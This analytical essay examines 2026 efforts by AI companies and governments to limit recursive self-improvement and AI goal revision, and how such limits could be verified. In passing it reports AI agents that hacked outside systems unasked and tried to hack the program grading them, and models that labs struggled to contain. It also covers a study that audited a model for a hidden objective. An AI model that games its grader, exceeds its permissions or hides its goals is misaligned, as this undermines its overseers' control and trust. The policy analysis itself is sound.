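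The June promise still has some value, because a company that has publicly stated its conditions for stopping is easier to hold to account if others meet them. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to make a similar offer over the hydrogen bomb, but Truman's government never tried it. However, the June promise moves the company from unilateral to coordinated restraint, so it will stop only if its rivals meet its conditions.

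Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The agents were pursuing something their developers did not want, but they need not have revised their goals to do so. Training could have given them the wrong goal from the start.

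Anthropic committed itself to only one of the three steps Amodei proposed. It would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, as supervisors working inside banks do. The other two steps, common limits among companies in democratic countries and cooperation with governments such as China's, depend on others.

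In late November Amodei announced two measures that slow Anthropic down directly. The company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It would also start an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

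The six-week delay is a real sacrifice, at least if it delays the finished model by as much. At twice the old pace, six weeks bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did before. But Anthropic's researchers could keep working in the meantime, and a company has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset. Outsiders also can't easily know what the schedule would otherwise have been.

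The 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back much less than the training delay. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, waiting 14 days to use it would lose Anthropic's researchers about three days' worth of work. But the wait may matter more than the training delay for goal revision, because it gives people time to examine a model before it helps shape its successor. The wait's value depends on whether their tests can detect a change in goals.

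### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading American companies made a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Amodei. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that it asks of a company with frontier models:

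- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

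All four layers of the accord, which no Chinese company signed, concern how carefully a company monitors its models. They do not limit how capable a model may be or how much of its own research a company may automate, so a company could comply fully and still race towards recursive self-improvement.

Outside auditors can achieve something without legal powers, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic's August report. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily and decided what METR could publish. No auditor has the power over a frontier model that the Federal Aviation Administration had over the 737 MAX, which it could ground without Boeing's agreement.

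Managers have long been able to ignore internal checks. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### What companies have given up

Some companies have accepted weaker products. In October the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot kept more than 80 percent of the improvement. It then published the model's weights, so others can retrain them to hack better and Moonshot cannot take them back.

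Anthropic gave up more when it declined to release Mythos to the public in April 2026 because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software. The company lost sales every month it held back a general release. But it kept using Mythos itself, and its research staff had credited the model in March with quadrupling their output. Withholding Mythos protected the public from hackers, but it did not slow the automation of AI research and may even have helped Anthropic keep its lead.

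OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Postponing the listing might reduce pressure from shareholders, but it does not in itself delay building AI. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a company accepting a penalty. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. But on 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a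 different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Anthropic kept to its position even though the customer was its own government, and it did not need any rival to refuse too. The company could bear the financial cost, since in November it still completed the largest initial public offering on record. Its restraint applied to how customers may use a finished model, and it had no objection to building more capable ones.

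In this case a government punished a company for showing restraint, which is a warning to anyone who relies on governments to enforce it. Yet the case also supports part of the argument that no army would want an AI that can revise its own goals. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority of the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A military that worries about a supplier changing how its AI behaves would be unlikely to buy an AI that could change its own goals.

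### The critics and the "race to the top"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. They object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, accuses Anthropic's executives of having "two faces", one for the public and one for investors.

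The institute timed its criticism to hurt Anthropic, and its account leaves out the uncertainty in METR's estimate. But Anthropic's own documents support the main charge. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and disclosed in its filing that Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the company's code.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down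 or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That admission is important because an unreleased model can still work on its successor.

Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic improves the whole industry by taking part in it, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

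There is some evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in early September, and before the end of the month five other companies had signed an accord calling for them. But the recent series of hacking incidents could explain the accord just as well, and outside evaluation is a small sacrifice compared with a delay. Other companies also followed Johnson Wax's example on CFCs, but they could do that without losing their business.

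Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a stronger objection. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster as well as to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that if those practices are still inadequate, the improvement in safety does not justify the acceleration. He may be too pessimistic about the practices, but he is right that copying them would not cancel out the extra speed.

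The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the company winning it should set the pace. The same doubt applies to Amodei's promise to stop, because the promise depends on his own judgement of the danger, and few people have more to lose by concluding that it is too great.

### Has any company promised not to build AI that changes its goals?

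No frontier AI company appears to have publicly promised not to build a system that revises its own top-level goals. Neither Anthropic's June paper nor any of the four layers of the White House accord contains such a promise. The companies' public commitments cover testing, security, outside access, model misuse and, most recently, the speed of self-improvement.

The companies' silence doesn't mean that any of them plans to build an AI that chooses its own purposes. If the self-interest argument is right, they would give up almost nothing by promising never to design one, and the reason they haven't promised may be that hardly anyone has asked. Moonshot and Anthropic made their sacrifices over hacking and military use, where they could identify the danger and decide what to withhold.

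A promise to prevent training from unintentionally changing an agent's goals would be far more demanding, since without a reliable test for such changes a company might have to hold back profitable agents. The accord's requirement to monitor alignment comes closest to such a promise, but each company decides what counts as a problem and whether to stop. Anthropic's 14-day wait could also help, but Amodei introduced it as a first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement.

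## Have governments acted, and could a limit on AI be verified?

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that failed to show restraint could endanger the public (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). By then about twenty governments had called for control of frontier AI. But no government appears to have limited recursive self-improvement or goal revision, and the United States and China had agreed to little beyond further talks.

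### Declarations and controls

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders headed by those of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want companies to test frontier models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

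The appeal's first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The appeal does not mention recursive self-improvement or AI that changes its own goals. Testing before deployment would also miss unreleased models that are already being used to develop their successors.

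Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards on 23 September. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

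During President Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the United States and China did take the smaller step of setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

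Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

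An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not require anyone to limit what they develop. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, an initiative of the French president, and promised to have ways of shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A shutdown mechanism would let people switch off an AI after it changed its goals, if they noticed the change and the AI could not stop them, but it would not prevent the change itself.

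Despite its speeches, the American government has used the law to restrain a frontier company. An executive order in June 2026 proposed a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This was a clear case of imposed restraint, but it lasted only 19 days. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government's actions amount to a licensing system in practice. But the executive order concerns models that a company is about to release, so it may not reach a model kept for internal research.

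European and Chinese rules leave much the same gap. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible danger, but the Act bans neither. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it, so they would not cover a Chinese company that used an AI only to build the next one.

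### Proposed limits

Members of the US Congress have proposed much stronger measures. In July, one Democrat and one Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to modify their own functions. That phrase could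 cover recursive self-improvement and goal revision, but also a coding agent that merely adds a line to its own instructions telling it to run tests first.

Representative Ro Khanna's plan is more precise. In late September he said he would introduce a Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change "their own core objectives" or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license training and deployment, regulate advanced chips and receive reports from auditors stationed inside every frontier company. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties.

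Of these proposals, Khanna's comes closest to an explicit ban on goal revision. It would work best against a company that deliberately built a system to choose its own purposes. Penalties for knowing violations would be much less effective if an agent's goals changed in training without anyone noticing.

Amodei's own proposal for legislation has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
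- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, and the September appeal includes no similar power. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

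The speed limit could be a waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities, like Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock put these figures into a forecasting group's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model. It is still fairly short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

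Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. If the delay is proportional to the wait, gaining even one year would require a wait of almost six months for every model. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the reason the delay is short does not depend on the exact numbers.

His fifth principle would need an agreed measure of how fast AI is advancing. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration varied so widely that a company accused of breaking the limit could easily find a calculation showing it had complied.

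Others want a complete stop. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act before another warning. More than 60 civil society groups and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. In a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to halt recursive self-improvement in particular and to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. Controlling market access would give governments some power over foreign developers, much as the United States and the European Union can refuse flights from unsafe airlines.

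None of these proposals is close to becoming American law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

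### The case against a limit

A limit would delay the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. Suppose advanced AI would eventually produce treatments that save a million lives a year. A 126-day delay would then lead to about 345,000 more deaths. But if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 800,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but the argument for a delay depends mostly on whether researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer, because the delay would not reduce the risk if everyone remained equally unprepared.

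Another objection is that rivals might not sign an agreement. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei shares this concern, but thinks the United States can slow China's progress in other ways while slowing its own. It could block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres, protect its models from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

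These measures might preserve the American lead for a while, but they would make a treaty harder to reach, because China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States worked to keep it behind. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason, and Fu's complaint about hegemony suggests that China would object too. A country may have to choose between coordinated restraint and a permanent lead.

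Limits could also concentrate power. A government that decides who may train the most capable models could favour its political allies or keep the best models for itself. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason to take that concern seriously. Large companies can also afford inspections and licences more easily than small ones. But power could become just as concentrated without a limit, since recursive self-improvement might let one company pull far ahead. The better response to this objection is to spread control over licensing, for example by letting courts review decisions.

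### What inspectors could count

Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Only a few factories can make the best ones, most of them belonging to the Taiwanese company TSMC, and those factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, build on this chokepoint in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. Combined with ordinary inspections, their proposals would work roughly as follows:

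1. Chipmakers record every advanced chip they produce in an international registry.
2. Sellers check who their customers are, and each new owner updates the registry.
3. Inspectors confirm that the chips are where the registry places them, and look for unregistered data centres.
4. Data centres report how many calculations each large training run uses, and inspectors compare the reports with the machines' own records.
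5. Governments fine violators, seize illegal chips or cut off their supply.

A large data centre is difficult to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a data centre with 100,000 of them can do about 10²⁰. With cooling and other equipment, it would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Its buildings and power lines would be visible in satellite images.

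It is much harder to tell what the data centre is doing. At full speed, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 28 hours:

10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so three days is a more realistic figure. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss the run.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because uranium used in a bomb is missing from the stock. A chip used to train a forbidden model is still in its rack and can be switched to other work, such as running a translation service. Inspectors can therefore estimate a company's computing capacity by counting its chips, but the count doesn't show how the chips were used.

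To close this gap, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest building limits into the hardware. A chip might stop working after a set number of calculations unless it received a new licence, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could assemble a larger cluster. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy. Even when they are, replacing the chips already in use could take years.

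### What stays hidden

Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, then after two years a training run just below the limit could produce a model that once required eight times as many calculations. Recursive self-improvement, which the limit is meant to contain, would weaken it faster. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, the halving time might fall to four months, and the same run could produce a model that once required 64 times as many calculations.

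Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to lower the threshold regularly, based on tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing. The EU can already change its threshold without a full vote of parliament. But the panel could only respond to algorithms it knew about, and a company would have a strong reason to keep its best ones secret.

Outsiders can also see little of the research inside a company. AI can write code, propose experiments and analyse results without a training run large enough to alert inspectors. To check a limit on this work, inspectors would need records of which models were used on which projects and who approved the changes. They would also have to talk to staff, as METR did at Anthropic, because the records may be incomplete.

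A waiting period would be easier to check than most limits on research. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished training a model and when it first used the model to improve another. Both events leave records, but a company could dispute when training finished, or release many small upgrades, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable.

Such visits reveal a lot, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. American companies would be very unlikely to show the same records to Chinese inspectors. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which is worse for chips because armies and businesses use them for many other purposes.

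A possible solution is equipment that detects only one thing, like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant. A device in a data centre might confirm that no large training run took place without revealing anything else about the work there. Brakel (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, urges countries to invest in such hardware so that the United States and China could one day sign an agreement. In the meantime, he wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement. That order makes sense because inspectors whom an American company might accept could verify a domestic limit, while an agreement with China has to wait for the hardware.

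### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2026, that model was the best open-weight model and was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models only because Anthropic had not published their weights.

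A short lag limits how long the leading companies could hold back alone. Amodei's longest proposed wait, 90 days, is about as long as the lead Raschka measured. A company that waited that long might be doing its research with models not much better than those its rivals could download for free. But the frontier companies' unreleased models are further ahead, so these companies have more room to wait than one would infer from the public figures.

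The lag might also grow if the leaders slowed down, since developers of open-weight models learn from the leaders' published methods and sometimes distil the leaders' models. Training a successor to a downloaded model also still takes many chips, far more than running the model does. Open weights therefore weaken a limit on recursive self-improvement without making it useless. They are a more serious problem for a ban on goal revision, because somebody could try to turn an existing model into an agent that rewrites its own goals, and the attempt would take far fewer chips than training the model did.

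### Two different limits

The conditions that separated successful from failed restraint in the past apply very differently to recursive self-improvement and goal revision. Goal revision needs two columns because a company might create it on purpose or by accident.

| Condition | Recursive self-improvement | Goal revision by design | Goal revision as a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to its owner | Very | Hardly | No, but the agents that risk it are |
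| Substitute | Slower research led by people | Stable AI services | Narrower, more closely supervised agents |
| Chokepoint | Advanced chips | Weak, because of open weights | Chips, but they reveal nothing about goals |
| Violations visible | To inspectors inside the company | In plans and code, if inspectors see them | Rarely |
| Capable actors | A few companies | Many | Every developer of capable agents |
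| Who bears the harm | Everyone | The builder first, perhaps then everyone | Users, perhaps then everyone |

Governments have much the same power to punish violations in all three cases. A government can fine or shut down a company on its own territory, but neither the United States nor China can easily force the other to comply.

A limit on recursive self-improvement has the advantages of a workable chokepoint and few parties. But Trump's description of AI as a winner-take-all race suggests the same fear of a rival that led Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Better inspections would help only if both governments first decided they would rather stop together than race.

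Governments should find it much easier to agree not to design AI that chooses its own goals. Neither side would gain much by cheating, so the agreement could survive with weak verification, as the ban on blinding lasers has. It would mainly need to deter occasional enthusiasts, and a domestic law like Khanna's could help deter them.

The difficulty is greatest where goals change as a side effect, starting with how to define the limit. Legislators can define a limit on recursive self-improvement with things they can count, such as days of waiting or the number of training changes that no human approved, but they have no similar measure of a goal. Suppose an AI prepares the training data for its successor, a tired engineer approves the data, and the successor turns out to care more about winning approval than about being right. The company might say that its engineer had specified the change,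 or that the earlier model already had that goal. A court would struggle to disprove either claim, because engineers cannot locate a goal inside a model.

Inspectors would then have to find out what goal the model is pursuing. The best evidence that they could comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward, then asked four teams to discover this objective. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer does. So inspectors would probably need the model's weights or training data, which are a company's most closely guarded secrets. The researchers had also planted the objective, and the teams knew there was something to find. A goal that had shifted slightly on its own might be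 harder to detect.

A limit based on an imperfect test would also be difficult to enforce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of every 1,000 new model versions have changed goals, and that a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The test would flag 9 of the changed versions, miss 1, and wrongly flag about 50 unchanged ones. A company that received a warning could therefore reply, correctly, that it was probably a false alarm.

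Regulators could instead control the circumstances in which an agent's goals are likely to change. They could require a person to approve the training objective of every new model, make companies keep earlier versions for comparison, and allow agents in high-risk jobs to learn only between rounds of testing. Inspectors can check whether a company follows these procedures, much as aviation regulators check how a manufacturer tests its planes. A company could follow them all and still produce an agent with the wrong goals, but Boeing's experience suggests that leaving the procedures to the company would be more dangerous.
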